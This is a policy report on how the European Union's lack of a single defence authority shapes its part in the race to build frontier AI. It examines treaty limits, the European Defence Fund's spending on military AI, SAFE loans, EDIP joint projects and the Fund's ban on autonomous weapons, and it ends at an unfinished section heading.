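# How blocs without a single defence authority affect the race to build frontier AI: the case of the European Union

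## Who decides on defence and AI in the European Union

The European Union is a bloc, a group of states with shared institutions that can act for all its members in some fields. Its 27 member states have given it power over trade, much of economic regulation and a common budget, but they have kept command of their armed forces and control of their security policy and nearly all military spending. This divided defence authority affects the part the Union can play in the competition to build the most capable AI systems, because governments now want those systems for their armed forces as well as their economies.

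Four institutions matter most. The Commission, the Union's executive, proposes laws and runs spending programmes. Ministers from the member states adopt laws and decisions in the Council. The European Council is a separate body in which heads of state or government set the general direction. The directly elected European Parliament adopts most laws jointly with the Council but has little say over defence.

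### Frontier AI and the race to build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, such as writing software, answering scientific questions and summarising intelligence reports, whereas older systems each did only one. Models improve quickly, so one that was at the frontier a year ago may now be well behind.

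In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to fourteen months. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had been about four months behind the best closed models since January. Chinese companies build the strongest open-weight models.

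Other measures show a closer contest. The United Nations University reported that the gap between the United States and China had essentially closed, since six American and Chinese developers stood within 25 points of each other on the Arena leaderboard in March 2026. Arena ranks models by the votes of users who compare two answers, and a 25-point lead means that users prefer the higher-rated model about 54% of the time. Several models now answer everyday questions well, so these votes are weak evidence about the hardest tasks. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI made a real advance in July 2026 with its Kimi K3 model. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 came third on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both American companies have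 since released stronger models.

No firm in the Union is close to this level. The Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington rates the French company Mistral and the German model Soofi as mid-tier at best, and notes that European computing still depends on American cloud companies.

Governments speak of a race because they expect the leader to gain military and economic advantages, and because each bases its own effort on what it expects its rivals to do. The International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), an Estonian think tank, attributes recent American policy to competition with China. In a national security memorandum, the US president urges the armed forces to adopt frontier AI faster and seeks to protect American models from Chinese influence. The think tank says European governments do not value speed for its own sake and care more about safe and accountable use.

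The word "race" covers several contests, and the race to build frontier AI is the one over capability. CEPA judges that the United States leads on capability and capital, China on cost and industrial capacity, and Ukraine, which is outside the Union, on battlefield use.

### Defence stays with the member states

The Union has only the powers its members have conferred on it in two treaties, the Treaty on European Union and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the Union must respect each state's essential functions, and national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State".

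The European Union can take joint action on defence, but it follows a separate procedure. Under Article 24 of the Treaty on European Union, it sets its foreign and security policy by unanimity, which means every member state must agree or at least not object. It cannot pass laws in this field.

Article 31 softens the unanimity rule by letting a government abstain and attach a formal declaration, as the Jacques Delors Institute (2026) points out. That government need not apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the Union and must not obstruct it. The decision falls if the states abstaining in this way make up at least a third of the members and a third of the population. Article 31 also lists a few cases in which the European Union can decide by majority, for instance when it carries out a policy already agreed, but paragraph 4 excludes any decision with military or defence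 implications. One government that votes against can therefore stop a joint defence decision. The others' only options are then to persuade it to abstain or to act outside the Union's framework.

Under Article 42 of the Treaty on European Union (2012 consolidated text), missions abroad rely on "capabilities provided by the Member States", so the Union has no forces of its own to equip with AI. A common defence would need a unanimous decision by the European Council and then approval by every member state under its own constitution. Member states must help one another against armed attack, but NATO remains the foundation of collective defence for those that belong to it. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists Ireland, Malta, Austria and Cyprus as the four member states outside NATO.

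Promises in this field are also hard to enforce. In *European Defence Under the Treaties*, the legal scholar Anna Horn (2025) notes that the Court of Justice can normally penalise a state for breaking Union law, but generally has no jurisdiction over foreign and security policy. The Council monitors compliance instead, and the treaties define no sanctions. Horn concludes that member states can agree to whatever they want in this field, but that their agreements are weak because nobody can force them to comply. A joint commitment to build a military AI system, or to renounce one, would be just as hard to enforce.

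Under Article 41(2) of the Treaty on European Union (2020 text), the common budget pays for foreign policy but not for operations with military or defence implications. Member states pay for those, normally in proportion to their national product, and a state that has abstained by formal declaration need not contribute. For example, governments have committed more than 10 billion euros in military aid to Ukraine since 2022 through the European Peace Facility, which draws directly on national budgets, according to the European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026). The agency collects figures from all 27 defence ministries.

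Governments can also keep arms contracts away from the Union's market rules. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in the European Union's 2016 text, allows them to do two things:

- withhold any information whose disclosure they consider contrary to their essential security interests;
- take the measures they think necessary to protect those interests in the production of and trade in arms.

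The exception for arms covers a list of products that the Council drew up in 1958 and can change only by unanimous vote. Measures a state takes under it must not distort competition in goods that have no specifically military purpose. Targeting software that an army commissions for its own use would fit the exception fairly easily, but a general-purpose model that banks and hospitals also buy would fit it badly.

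Meershoek (2022) traces the article to the 1950s, when an attempt to create a European Defence Community failed and the founders of the economic community instead protected their military sovereignty through an exception. Meershoek finds that governments still rely on it extensively when they buy military equipment. National governments also control arms exports, and the Robert Schuman Foundation's *Arms export controls, European cooperative programmes and Strategic autonomy* (2026) describes this control as a crucial part of each state's foreign policy.

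### What the Union controls, and how it uses it for defence

Outside defence, the Union has real powers, several of which directly affect AI. They differ in how much discretion they leave to national governments.

| Field | Kind of power | Effect on member states | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade, customs, competition | Exclusive | Only the Union can legislate | Export rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses |
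| Single market | Shared | National law gives way once the Union has acted | The AI Act, the Union's general law on AI |
| Research | Shared, but parallel | National programmes continue beside the Union's | Horizon Europe, the main research programme |
| Industry | Supporting | The Union can fund and coordinate, but cannot harmonise national laws | Subsidies for ammunition production |

Most such laws follow the ordinary procedure, in which the Commission makes a proposal and Parliament and the Council adopt it together. The Council decides by qualified majority, which requires 55% of the member states representing 65% of the population, so no single government has a veto.

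The Commission has used this difference to build a defence policy on economic powers. Horn examines the legal bases. A 2023 regulation that subsidises joint purchases of weapons rests on Article 173, on industry. Another from the same year, which supports ammunition factories, combines Article 173 with Article 114, on the single market. The European Union's *EDIP Regulation* (2025), which set up the European Defence Industry Programme, rests on both, along with articles on cooperation with non-member countries and on financial rules. Article 41(2) concerns the cost of operations, so it does not prevent the common budget from paying for the European Defence Fund, the programme for cross-border military research and development.

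Horn doubts that this can go on without limit. When the legal basis of a measure is disputed, the Court looks for its "centre of gravity", the main aim shown by its content. A law meant mainly to build military strength, and only incidentally to help industry, might fail that test. Drafters cannot avoid the test by citing both kinds of article, because a procedure that needs unanimity cannot be combined with one that needs a majority. The programmes have remained in place so far, and Horn sees the ingenuity of their legal design as a sign that the treaties no longer fit what governments want from them.

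One dispute, over Security Action for Europe (SAFE), the Union's 150 billion euro loan scheme for defence purchases, has already reached the Court of Justice. SAFE uses Article 122, an emergency clause that leaves Parliament out of the decision. Finabel (2026), an organisation of European land forces, sets out Parliament's argument that the industry article should have applied. The dispute is about the choice between these two articles, not the line between defence and industry. According to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)* page, Parliament asked the judges to keep the loans in force while they decide.

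The Union can pay companies to develop a military technology and encourage governments to buy it together, but national governments decide whether to buy it, put it into service and use it.

### The division in figures

EU member states spent 418 billion euros on defence in 2025, or 2.2% of their combined GDP, according to the European Defence Agency, which projects 454 billion for 2026. The European Defence Fund's 2025 call offered 1.065 billion euros, with 460 million for research and 605 million for development. This was about 0.25% of what the member states spent. Germany's defence budget alone, which the European Parliamentary Research Service puts at 95 billion euros for 2025, was nearly ninety times as large as the call.

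The comparison is rough, partly because a call commits money to projects that run for several years, while the 418 billion is a single year's spending. Research is also a small part of any defence budget, and the fund's call equals about 6% of the 17 billion euros that member states spent on military research and development. Some civilian programmes, including Horizon Europe, pay for AI work that armed forces can later use. The SAFE loans change the comparison little, since governments borrow the money, choose the equipment and repay the debt. None of these adjustments brings the Union's share near that of its larger members.

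In 2025 the United States spent about 920 billion euros on defence, a little over twice the Union's total, through one defence department. The agency finds that national approaches still dominate in the Union. European joint purchases made up 11% of equipment procurement in 2025, and a few states account for most of the research money.

The Union's share may grow. The Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI) in Rome cites a proposal of 131 billion euros for defence and space in the Union's 2028–34 budget, or just under 19 billion a year. Even if all of that went to defence, it would equal only about 3.4% of the 547 billion euros that the agency projects member states may be spending annually by 2029. The Council must also approve the long-term budget unanimously.

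### Three roles and how to recognise them

The Union's leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI at an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). António Costa, President of the European Council, had announced that they would discuss competitiveness, "AI sovereignty" and international cooperation on governance, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026) named the guests as Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Costa asked for faster adoption, fewer critical dependencies and more investment, as well as supervision of AI. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the Commission, estimated that technological sovereignty in the broad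 sense would require at least 500 billion euros.

Those aims point towards different roles, and a speech can support all of them at once. Conduct is better evidence.

A **race participant** spends to gain or keep a lead in frontier AI and adjusts to its rivals' moves. Someone under its authority must be training models at or near the frontier. Judging by China's record, "near" means that its best model trails by months on an index such as Epoch AI's, where China's widest gap since 2023 has been fourteen months. Its budgets and official plans should aim at leading, since many governments fund AI only to help their firms use it. Its effort should also change when a rival's does, which is the hardest part to observe. European defence budgets have risen steeply, for example, but Russia's war against Ukraine explains much of the rise. Evidence of racing would be a change in spending or rules that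 follows an American or Chinese advance in AI and that no other event explains.

A **restraint coalition** is a group of states that limits its own AI development or use and tries to make others do the same. The limits must bind its members and require them to give up something of value. A state with no frontier laboratory gives up little by promising not to train a dangerous model, so its promise is weak evidence of restraint. The pressure on others must also be visible, for instance in a treaty offer, a condition for entering its market or a control on exports that rivals need. A coalition that restricts its companies but not its armed forces is restrained only in civilian AI.

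A **dependent customer** relies on frontier AI that others build and control. A buyer with several suppliers and a usable alternative at home is not dependent, even if it buys from abroad, because it can switch. The signs of dependence are that the most capable models in use come from foreign companies, that those companies or their governments could withdraw access, and that no substitute of similar quality is available soon enough to matter.

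One actor can fit more than one of these descriptions, for example by buying American models today while financing its own laboratory. Because defence authority is divided, which description fits also depends on which actor is examined. The Commission can set market rules and fund computing centres, and a company such as Mistral can train models, but the 27 national governments decide on the military use of AI, and they may not all act alike.

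## How the European Defence Fund pays for military AI

The European Defence Fund (EDF) started in 2021 and runs until the end of 2027. It gives grants for military research and development to groups of companies, universities and research institutes from several countries. The Commission uses it to pay directly for AI that armed forces may one day use.

By December 2025 the fund had supported 224 projects with about 4 billion euros, according to the European Commission's *Commission continues to strengthen European collaborative defence research and development* (2025). The 2025 call added 57 projects and 1 billion euros, bringing the total above 5 billion, according to the Commission's *EDF 2025 Call Results*.

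Official documents give several figures for the fund's seven-year budget. The Commission first proposed 13 billion euros, but the fund began with about 8 billion. A technology programme later added 1.5 billion, while almost 2.2 billion went to other Union schemes, including a satellite network and the European Defence Industry Programme. That leaves 7.3 billion, the figure in the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025).

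### From shared priorities to a signed grant

National governments first agree on a list of military needs called the Capability Development Plan. European Commission officials use it to draft an annual work programme that sets out the topics open for bids and the money for each. Governments propose far more topics than the budget can support, so the Commission considers choosing about 30 a year the hardest part of the work.

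Under Article 34 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the Commission needs a favourable opinion from a committee of national representatives to adopt the programme. The committee votes by qualified majority, so a single government cannot veto a research programme as it can a joint military operation. Parliament has no vote at this stage. *The interim evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (Clapp, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports that members of Parliament have repeatedly asked for a procedure that would let them object.

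Companies then form a consortium of at least three organisations from three different member states or associated countries. At least three of them must be independent of one another, so a single corporate group cannot bid through its subsidiaries. Norway has taken part as an associated country from the start, and a December 2025 amendment added Ukraine. The three-country rule does not apply to feasibility studies or to disruptive technology, which the regulation defines as technology that radically changes how armed forces operate. Disruptive projects need only two organisations from two countries, according to the European Commission's *The European Defence Fund in detail*.

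In practice, consortia are much larger than the minimum, with an average of 19 participants from eight countries and sometimes more than 50. Large companies told the European Commission that they add partners to score well on new cross-border cooperation, an award criterion that counts double. Coordinating so many partners can use up much of a small grant.

Recipients must also have their management in the Union or an associated country, and no other country or foreign company may control them. Article 9 allows an exception if the host government approves guarantees that the foreign owner cannot restrict the work, see sensitive information or control the results. Avio Aero, an Italian subsidiary of the American company General Electric, takes part in two projects under this exception, as Clapp notes. Of the projects from the 2021 to 2023 calls, 24% include at least one foreign-controlled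 organisation. Companies based outside the Union and its associated countries can cooperate with a consortium, but the fund does not pay their costs.

Independent experts with security clearance score the bids on six criteria, which include innovation, cross-border cooperation and reduced reliance on suppliers outside the Union. About a third of bids succeed. The Commission awards the grants after the committee of national representatives has voted again.

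The share of costs that the fund covers falls sharply when a project reaches the prototype stage.

| Activity | Basic maximum | Maximum with all bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Research, studies and design | 100% | 100% |
| Building a prototype | 20% | 55% |
| Testing, qualification and certification | 80% | 100% |

The fund covers a larger share of a development project's costs if the project includes smaller companies or belongs to Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), a framework in which groups of member states commit to joint defence projects. If a prototype costs 10 million euros, the fund pays at most 2 million without these bonuses and 5.5 million with all of them. Governments or the companies must pay the rest. The Commission designed the fund this way because a government that has paid for a prototype has a reason to buy the finished product.

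From the prototype stage onwards, a consortium must also submit non-binding statements from at least two governments that they intend to buy the product or use the technology. The Union does not own what the development grants produce, so the results reach armed forces only if a national defence ministry later signs a contract.

### How much of the money goes to AI

The 2026 work programme offers 1 billion euros for 31 topics. Ten calls for proposals cover 28 of them, and the Commission handles the other three without a call. Half the money goes to major equipment such as a missile interceptor, a battle tank and a rocket launcher. A quarter goes to newer technologies, and the last quarter to a scheme for small companies and innovators.

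Three of the 28 call topics in the European Commission's *2026 call topic descriptions* (2025) name AI in their titles. Two of them fund a contest in which teams use swarms of small robots and drones to work out what is happening on a battlefield. One pays the teams and the other pays the organiser. The third covers AI for military decisions and training. This count misses AI inside other equipment, such as a semi-autonomous ship and an electronic warfare system that analyses enemy signals.

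The fund's past spending on AI is just as hard to identify, because none of its budget categories covers only AI. The closest is "digital transformation", which received 203.7 million euros between 2021 and 2025, or 3.8% of the total, but it also covers projects such as military cloud services. Disruptive technologies received another 226.1 million, which paid for research on quantum devices, lasers and hypersonic flight as well as drones. If all the money in both categories had gone to AI, spending on it would have averaged about 86 million euros a year.

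The law requires the fund to spend between 4% and 8% of its budget on disruptive technologies. Their share of awards was 4.3%, close to the minimum. Think tanks that the Commission consulted asked for a larger share and named AI and autonomous systems as priorities.

Ukrainian forces use surveillance and threat-recognition software from the AI4DEF project, according to the European Commission's *The European Defence Fund* (2025). The project began under a smaller programme that preceded the fund. The Commission has also copied DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, by running contests in which several teams tackle the same problem and organisers measure their systems in the same way. Earlier contests dealt with finding hidden explosives and processing human language, but the Commission considers it too early to draw firm conclusions from them.

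### One AI topic in the 2026 programme

Under the topic on military decisions and training (EDF-2026-RA-SIMTRAIN-MSAI), the European Commission asks consortia to study whether they can create a common AI framework for European armed forces. The framework would be a shared set of simulations, historical data, military doctrine and software interfaces on which countries could develop their own tools. The Commission wants these tools to connect to the systems that commanders already use, and to be simple enough for officers with no training in computer science.

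Each consortium must work on at least two of four uses:

- testing how well linked military systems perform together, with AI generating the terrain and the scenario and then analysing the results;
- teamwork between people and AI, including how control passes from one to the other;
- proposing and comparing possible courses of action during an operation, then drafting the orders;
- creating simulated data to train AI for situations that are too dangerous or too rare to record.

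In high-risk decisions a human operator must keep the final say, and the AI must be able to explain its recommendations.

The topic has a budget of 16 million euros, with a limit of 8 million for each proposal. Consortia can spend the money on research, studies and designs, including demonstrations, but not on a prototype or formal testing. Any usable product would need another grant or a national contract.

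The Commission adopted the topic on 17 December 2025. The fund's officials usually choose winners in the year after a call and sign most grants by the end of that year, which here means the end of 2027. Projects last about three years on average, so results would arrive around 2030. Frontier models improve so quickly that those available by then will be very different from the 2026 models a consortium plans its work around.

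The topic's budget is also far too small to pay for a frontier model. Laboratories seldom publish their training costs, but researchers at Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The biggest grant under this topic would cover about a hundredth of that sum. One such run would use up most of the fund's entire 2026 budget, which also covers tanks, ships and missiles.

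The topic requires the framework to "use pre-existing foundation models", the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular tasks. Companies would supply the data, simulations and interfaces around a model that somebody else has trained. The fund is therefore paying for military applications of AI, and none of its 2026 topics covers training a new frontier model.

The topic sets no requirement for where the foundation model comes from, but the regulation bars countries outside the fund, and organisations established or managed there, from controlling or restricting a project's results. A consortium that relied on an American model running in the supplier's data centres would probably struggle to comply, because the supplier could withdraw access. An open-weight model that the consortium ran itself would fit the rule better. The strongest of these are Chinese, which raises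 security questions, and Mistral is the obvious European alternative.

### The ban on funding autonomous weapons

Article 10(6) of the regulation applies to every topic. It bars the fund from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice of targets and the decision to attack in strikes against people. Turek (2024) describes the regulation as the first binding act at the international level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons, in *The European Defence Fund*, a report for the British organisation Article 36.

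The ban has an exception for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures, so the Fund can pay for a system that detects an incoming missile and shoots it down without waiting for an operator. The ban also covers only strikes against humans, so it would not apply to a drone that attacks other drones.

Because the regulation requires only the "possibility" of meaningful human control, a weapon that lets an operator approve each strike appears to qualify for funding even if an army could later switch that function off. The regulation defines 24 terms but not "meaningful human control", so the Commission and its advisers must decide what it means for each bid.

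The European Commission carries out an ethics check before signing a grant. Applicants fill in a questionnaire about their own project, and the Commission, helped by independent experts, screens any bid that raises concerns. It screened 142 proposals from the 2021 to 2023 calls and sent six of them to a full assessment. Checking a project after the grant has begun is harder. The Commission accepted security arrangements that do not give it automatic access to project documents and results, which its project officers describe as a considerable challenge. If a consortium began developing a prohibited weapon, the officials overseeing the grant might not see the evidence.

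The ban applies only to the fund's money. A government can develop the same weapon with its own budget, and the Union has no power to stop it. Under the definition of a restraint coalition used here, the clause is weak evidence of restraint, because it limits only a programme worth about 1 billion euros a year. The clause could become stronger if international law changed, because Article 10(6) also excludes any weapon that international law prohibits, and a recital reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476* links eligibility to future developments in that law. A treaty against autonomous weapons would therefore narrow what the fund can pay for without any amendment to the regulation.

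### Duplication, delay and uptake

The Commission published its interim evaluation of the fund in June 2025, when none of the fund's projects had finished. The findings therefore rest mostly on spending data and information from about 330 companies, governments and other organisations. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2025), the Commission's internal quality-control body, gave the draft a "positive with reservations" opinion and found that the data did not allow a robust judgement of the fund's effectiveness. It also objected to an economic model that predicted benefits, because a forecast cannot show what the fund has already achieved. The final version still includes the forecast, with a warning about its limits.

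#### Duplication

The evaluation concluded that the fund had reduced fragmentation, and Clapp reports that the evaluation also confirmed a drop in duplication. The spending figures support the narrower claim that the fund has created new cooperation but has not persuaded governments to move much of their own research money into joint projects. The European Commission estimates that joint European defence research grew from about 250 million euros in 2022 to 580 million in 2025, but 300 million of the 2025 figure is the fund's own money. Other joint research grew only from 250 million to 280 million.

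The fund matters much more in some member states than in others. In each of 15 member states, organisations received at least as much from the fund in 2021 as their government spent on all military research and development. In those countries, a Commission topic on AI can shape the national research agenda. The fund has much less influence over the larger powers, which still run competing programmes. Clapp gives the example of next-generation fighter aircraft, with France, Germany and Spain working on one while Italy developed another with Britain and Japan.

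The fund is also shrinking relative to member states' spending on military research. It equalled about 11% of that spending in 2023, but its 2025 call equalled about 6%, because national budgets grew while the fund stayed near 1 billion euros a year.

#### Delay

The fund is slow, and some of the delay is deliberate. For the 2023 calls, more than 20 months passed between the work programme and a signed grant. Applicants had nearly eight months to prepare their bids, partly because companies had asked for more time. The Commission then took 176 days to announce the results, down from 223 in 2021, and signing the grants took another 213 days, up from 147.

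Much of the remaining delay comes from national governments. Before they pay their share of a development project, they usually have to agree on costs and on who may use the resulting technology, which takes more than two years. Companies told the European Commission that no Union-funded defence project had all its national money in place when the grant was signed. The problem is growing as projects reach the expensive prototype stage. Governments and companies had to cover about 12% of project costs in the 2021 round and 29% in the 2023 round.

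National export controls apply even inside the Union, and they cover documents as well as equipment. In some projects, partners waited between 10 and 18 months for permission to exchange files. This is a serious obstacle for AI, because partners have to share data and software continually while they build a system.

#### Uptake

Half of the member states that answered the Commission's questionnaire said they were already buying results from the fund or its predecessors, or were likely to do so soon. The other half said it was too early to tell. The clearest successes are in conventional equipment. Belgium and the Netherlands have ordered 12 minehunting ships that carry technology from two earlier projects, and France, Italy, Spain and Greece have expressed interest in a jointly developed patrol ship.

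Companies are less confident. Some doubted that armed forces would buy their products even if they met every requirement, because a ministry's statement of intent does not oblige it to buy. They also complained that the fund could not move as fast as Ukraine, where developers improve weapons with constant feedback from soldiers.

#### The Commission's reply

The Commission has accepted much of this criticism. In June 2025 it proposed simpler award criteria, more grants without competition for consortia that have already proved themselves, and funding for tests in Ukraine. It promised a stronger link between the fund's projects and national purchases. It is also considering a new type of grant for groups of governments, which would then place the research contracts themselves. This would involve the eventual buyers from the start and could settle the questions of cost and ownership before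 work begins.

Since December 2025, EU law has allowed governments to transfer some of the Union money they manage, such as regional funds, into the EDF. They can use it to cover up to the full cost of prototypes and tests, which would remove the need for a separate national contribution. Each government still decides whether to transfer the money.

The Commission wants to move defence research from the fund after 2027 into a European Competitiveness Fund of about 410 billion euros, which would also cover civilian research, according to the European Policy Centre's *EDF 2.0*. Agence Europe's *European Defence Fund is a success and should therefore be continued* reports that a Commission official, Sylvia Kainz-Huber, argued at a parliamentary hearing in March 2026 for keeping the present fund's approach with an appropriate budget.

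## Joint procurement and national purchases of military AI

Technology from the European Defence Fund reaches soldiers only when a defence ministry buys the finished product. The Union has 27 defence ministries, each with its own budget, procedures and favoured suppliers. The Commission encourages joint procurement, in which two or more states buy the same equipment through one contract or procedure. Its main tools are SAFE loans and European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP) grants. Governments can use the loans for AI, but the Commission intends most of the money for ammunition, missiles, air defence and ground combat equipment.

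### Why 27 buyers matter for software

Most of the cost of software comes before the first sale, because extra copies cost almost nothing. Suppose a company spends 50 million euros on a program that recognises vehicles in drone footage, and another 5 million to adapt it to an army's equipment. Ten armies that accept the same version can split the 55 million and pay 5.5 million each. If each wants its own adaptation, the total rises to 100 million. If each hires a different company to start from scratch, the total is 550 million.

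Military AI also needs data, and footage from several armies gives a model training examples of more kinds of terrain, weather and enemy equipment than footage from one. NetLaw, a law firm, describes European defence data as split between national stores, old computer systems and individual weapons programmes. According to Militarnyi's *EU to Create Its Own Defense Data-Sharing Platform Without the U.S*, governments have relied on nationally preferred providers to store and share this data, and the Union plans a common data space for defence AI by 2030. The European Defence Agency, which is behind the plan, presented a blueprint in January 2026, according to its *Webinar* (2026). The blueprint covers secure sharing, the conditions for access and how countries keep control of their data.

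Member states also issue security clearances under their own laws, and even the SAFE rules rely on these national clearances. Governments often recognise one another's clearances, but a company selling to several armies may still need separate approval for its offices and computer systems. This is harder for a young software company than for an established arms manufacturer with security staff in several countries.

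European armies expect to fight side by side, so their systems must exchange information and interpret it the same way. If one country's AI labels an approaching object a hostile drone and its neighbour's labels it a bird, commanders need a quick way to compare the evidence. The German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (2026) warns that allies will struggle to field compatible systems unless they share at least a baseline standard for particular military uses of AI. Conflicting standards could also split the market into separate pools of technology and capital.

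Having many buyers has some benefits. A company that one ministry rejects can try another, armies can compare rival products, and a flaw in one system does not disable every force. Sharing data formats and test results would give governments much of the gain from cooperation even if they kept buying different products.

### SAFE loans

*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1106* allows the Commission to borrow up to 150 billion euros on the financial markets and lend it to member states. A government first submits a plan listing its intended purchases and their cost. The Commission assesses the plan, and the Council approves the loan. The government can then receive up to 15% of the loan in advance and claim the rest in instalments until the end of 2030. The loans last up to 45 years, and governments may not have to repay any principal for the first ten.

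The joint procurement requirement is easy to meet. A purchase counts as joint if a borrowing member state buys with one other member state, Ukraine, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. A government could buy alone if it signed the contract by 30 May 2026 and took steps to open it to other countries. Thirteen pairs of member states could therefore buy 13 incompatible AI systems and still meet the requirement.

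The rules on suppliers are stricter. The limits on foreign management and control resemble those of the European Defence Fund, although SAFE also accepts foreign-owned companies that have passed investment screening. SAFE adds a rule that components from outside the Union and the four partner countries above may account for at most 35% of the estimated cost of the product's components.

AI is in category two of the regulation, along with larger drones, air and missile defence, and electronic warfare. Contractors in this category must also be free to change the product's design without restrictions from an outside country, and must have the legal authority to replace or remove any component that such a country restricts.

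For AI, this rule on design matters more than the limit on foreign components. A drone with 100,000 euros' worth of components might include a 10,000-euro licence for an American AI model. The licence is 10% of the component cost, well below the 35% limit, but the drone fails the design rule if the licence or American export law stops the manufacturer from replacing the model. The rule protects the manufacturer's right to switch, but it cannot guarantee that an equally good European model exists.

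The design rule applies only to "defence products", which the regulation defines by reference to a 2009 directive on defence procurement. For other goods that armed forces need, governments only have to set "appropriate eligibility conditions". A ministry's subscription to a general-purpose AI assistant for office work would probably fall under this looser requirement.

#### Who has borrowed

The first SAFE loan approvals, in January 2026, covered 38 billion euros for eight countries, according to CMS's *SAFE program to strengthen European defence capabilities*. The law firm expected Poland, France, Romania, Hungary and Italy to be among the main borrowers. Poland had by far the largest provisional allocation, at 43.7 billion euros. France's allocation is 15 billion, and Hungary's loan of 5.4 billion completed the first round in October, according to Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary’s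 €5.4bn defence loan* (2026). Germany, which has the Union's largest defence budget and can borrow cheaply on its own, did not apply.

Some governments asked for less than the Commission had expected, which left 21.3 billion euros for a second round. Nine countries applied for 12.1 billion of it, according to The Brussels Times' *Nine nations seek record defence funding in EU's Security Action plan* (2026). They would spend about three-quarters on their own forces and the rest on cooperation with Ukraine. More than 9 billion euros remains unclaimed, so a shortage of loans is not limiting joint purchases of AI.

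The Commission's announcements give no figure for AI. For the second round, the Commission asked governments to prioritise air and missile defence, drones and counter-drone systems, and ammunition and missiles (The Brussels Times, *EU’s €21.3b SAFE loans seek defence upgrades, co-operation with Ukraine*, 2026). Most AI that governments buy with SAFE money is therefore likely to be part of drones and air defence systems.

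### The European Defence Industry Programme

EDIP offers 1.5 billion euros in 2026 and 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission adopts €1.5 billion work programme*, more than 700 million will go towards increasing production of equipment such as missiles and counter-drone systems. Large joint projects will receive 325 million, and start-ups and smaller companies will get 100 million in equity. Joint purchases will receive 240 million according to the Commission, or 250 million according to Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils work programme and breakdown of funding for EDIP programme*.

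Each joint purchase can receive up to 20 million euros, so the Commission's 240 million could fund 12 purchases at the maximum rate. That is about 120 million a year, or roughly 0.1% of what member states spent on defence equipment in 2025. The grants can help with the extra cost of cooperating, but governments must pay for nearly all the equipment themselves. The Commission's examples are counter-drone equipment, air and missile defence, and ground and naval combat systems. An earlier programme of joint-purchase grants was similar. Its five projects covered air defence, armoured vehicles and ammunition, according to a Commission representative quoted by 112.ua.

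#### The five joint projects of July 2026

EDIP also created European Defence Projects of Common Interest, in which groups of countries develop and buy equipment on a much larger scale. Governments submitted nine proposals by the end of May 2026, and in July the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026) recommended five of them. The table below lists each project's participants, its cost, and the parts where AI seems most likely to be useful.

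| Project | Countries, including Norway and Ukraine where they take part | Estimated cost | Likely uses of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECODER (drones and counter-drone systems) | 28 | €3.5–5 billion by 2033 | Navigation, target recognition |
| Integrated Maritime and Seabed Defence | 17 | €43–72 billion by 2045 | Detecting threats to ships, cables and pipelines |
| SPACE (military satellites) | 16 | Up to €24 billion by 2034 | Analysing images and signals |
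| EU-FIAMD (air and missile defence) | 16 | €55–80 billion by 2040 | Combining radar data, tracking missiles |
| Eastern Flank Watch (eastern border) | 15 | €60–100 billion by 2036 | Surveillance, command systems, drone defence |

The Commission published no AI share for any of the five projects, and its descriptions of them do not mention AI. The Council approved the projects on 28 September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU member states unite on drones, missile defence, and seabed security* (2026). Some of the July figures have since changed. Großwald's *Council Identifies the First Five European Defence Projects of Common Interest* (2026) reports 17 to 28 participants per project and costs of up to 80 billion euros, so the July ceiling of 100 billion for Eastern Flank Watch must have fallen.

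The upper July estimates add up to 281 billion euros, and EDIP's 325 million would cover about 0.1% of that. The rest depends mainly on national budgets and any money the Union adds after 2027. Council approval makes a project eligible for Union money but does not commit any government to buy.

The European Defence Data Space for AI, the only proposal with AI in its name, did not make the list. It would address the scattering of national data. The European Commission held it back with three other proposals, including one for robotic combat units, because their objectives were not clear enough and their plans were not mature. All four may still receive EDIP money for further development. In November defence ministers also endorsed eight areas for joint development, including a secure defence cloud, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *EU agrees on eight areas for defence cooperation* (2026).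 Such a cloud could give countries a common place to store data and run AI, but endorsing it as a priority falls well short of signing a contract.

### How far governments are from the 35 per cent target

In 2007 defence ministers agreed that European countries should make 35% of their equipment purchases together. The Commission has since set a goal of 40% by the end of 2027. The European Defence Agency's figure for European joint purchases in 2025 was 11%, as noted earlier, but EconoTimes' *Pierrakakis Urges Shared Defense Buying as EU Budgets Face Strain* (2026) cites the same agency as putting collaborative purchases at 24% of 115 billion euros.

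The higher number probably includes purchases made with partners outside the Union, whereas the target concerns European cooperation. The 35% target was equivalent to about 40 billion euros. The two estimates correspond to about 13 billion and 28 billion, so governments missed the target in both cases.

Both percentages cover all equipment, so neither shows how much AI governments buy together. SAFE should raise the joint share in the next few years, but the increase could come from joint orders of artillery shells rather than shared AI systems.

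### What governments buy on their own

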